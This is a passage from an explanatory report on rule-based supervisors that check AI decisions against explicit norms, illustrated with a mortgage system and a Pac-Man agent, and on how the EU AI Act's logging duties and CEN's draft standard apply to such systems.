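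The box can also be too tight or too loose. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider two caps on the interest rate, one at 1.5 times the central bank's rate and the other at 2 percentage points above it. If the central bank's rate is 4%, both caps are 6%. If the central bank's rate falls to zero, the first cap would require interest-free loans. The team worry that the second cap might be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

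The main advantage is that the same checks work for a neural network, a list of rules or a human clerk. The drawback is that the norms don't determine how the system chooses among permitted actions. If payments would take 35% of a customer's income, the first norm allows the bank to lend or refuse. An auditor can confirm that a refusal broke no norm, but can't tell whether the reason for it was sensible. The same is true of Pac-Man's choice among permitted moves.

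Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet implemented and tested the glass box. Their supervisor comes close to it, since it applies explicit norms and constitutive rules to a policy without inspecting the policy's internals. It acts earlier than the glass box, removing forbidden actions before the agent can choose them.

Aler Tubella and colleagues expect explicit norms to help people trust a system as much as it deserves, but they did not test this with users. The best evidence from the supervisors is that Neufeld and colleagues used their own violation reports to find dangerous places in the maze and write new norms. But they had built the system and knew its logic, so this is weak evidence that a bank customer or a judge could do the same. Written rules can also mislead experts. The handwritten airline rules that Yu and colleagues used were short and readable, yet they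 wrongly blocked customers from changing cabin.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes logging compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The mortgage system would therefore probably count as high-risk, while Pac-Man would not. In the Act's original wording from 2024, three articles matter most:

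- The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out what a system must be able to do. It must record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to monitor its operation.
- Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, part of a law firm's guide to the Act, covers providers, the companies that put a system on the market. They must keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months.
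- The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must also monitor it and report serious incidents.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

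Violation reports alone would probably not satisfy Article 12. A mortgage system could have a compliant option at every decision for a year, and the supervisor would then record nothing. A supervisor that logs its conclusions at every decision would come much closer to satisfying the article, because the owner could show which facts the system had, which options the norms ruled out and how often the system had to violate a norm.

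Such a log would still cover only what the norms mention. CEN, the European standards body, is drafting a standard on how to meet Article 12. In the May 2026 draft of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the events to record can include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security and data quality. A supervisor that receives only a list of facts and options would miss most of these. The draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. To verify that for a learning agent, an auditor would also need to know which version of the policy was running.

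The details could still change. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that neither this standard nor its international counterpart was final, and CEN plans publication for May 2027. Under one of the draft's stricter rules, which covers irreversible harm, an owner would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause, which could take far longer than six months.

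A complete log of the machine may still omit what the people around it did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the bank's refund example, the checker confirms that a supervisor approved the refund but has no record of whether the supervisor read the request first.

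Alcaraz cites the Act when arguing that society can no longer tolerate the opacity of systems that learn from data, but the logging duty in Article 12 is about tracing events and does not require anyone to write norms down. A thorough log of a neural network's inputs and outputs might satisfy it without explaining any decision. A proof trace goes further than the article requires by recording why an action was forbidden.

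Because a norm base can be edited, it also raises the legal question of whether an edit is a substantial modification, which a fixed system avoids. CEN's draft, which follows the Act closely here, defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider's first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Editing one line of the mortgage norms takes seconds and no retraining, but it could change who gets a loan. A provider who expects to revise the norms should describe the likely changes in that first assessment and log every version of the norm base with the date it took effect.
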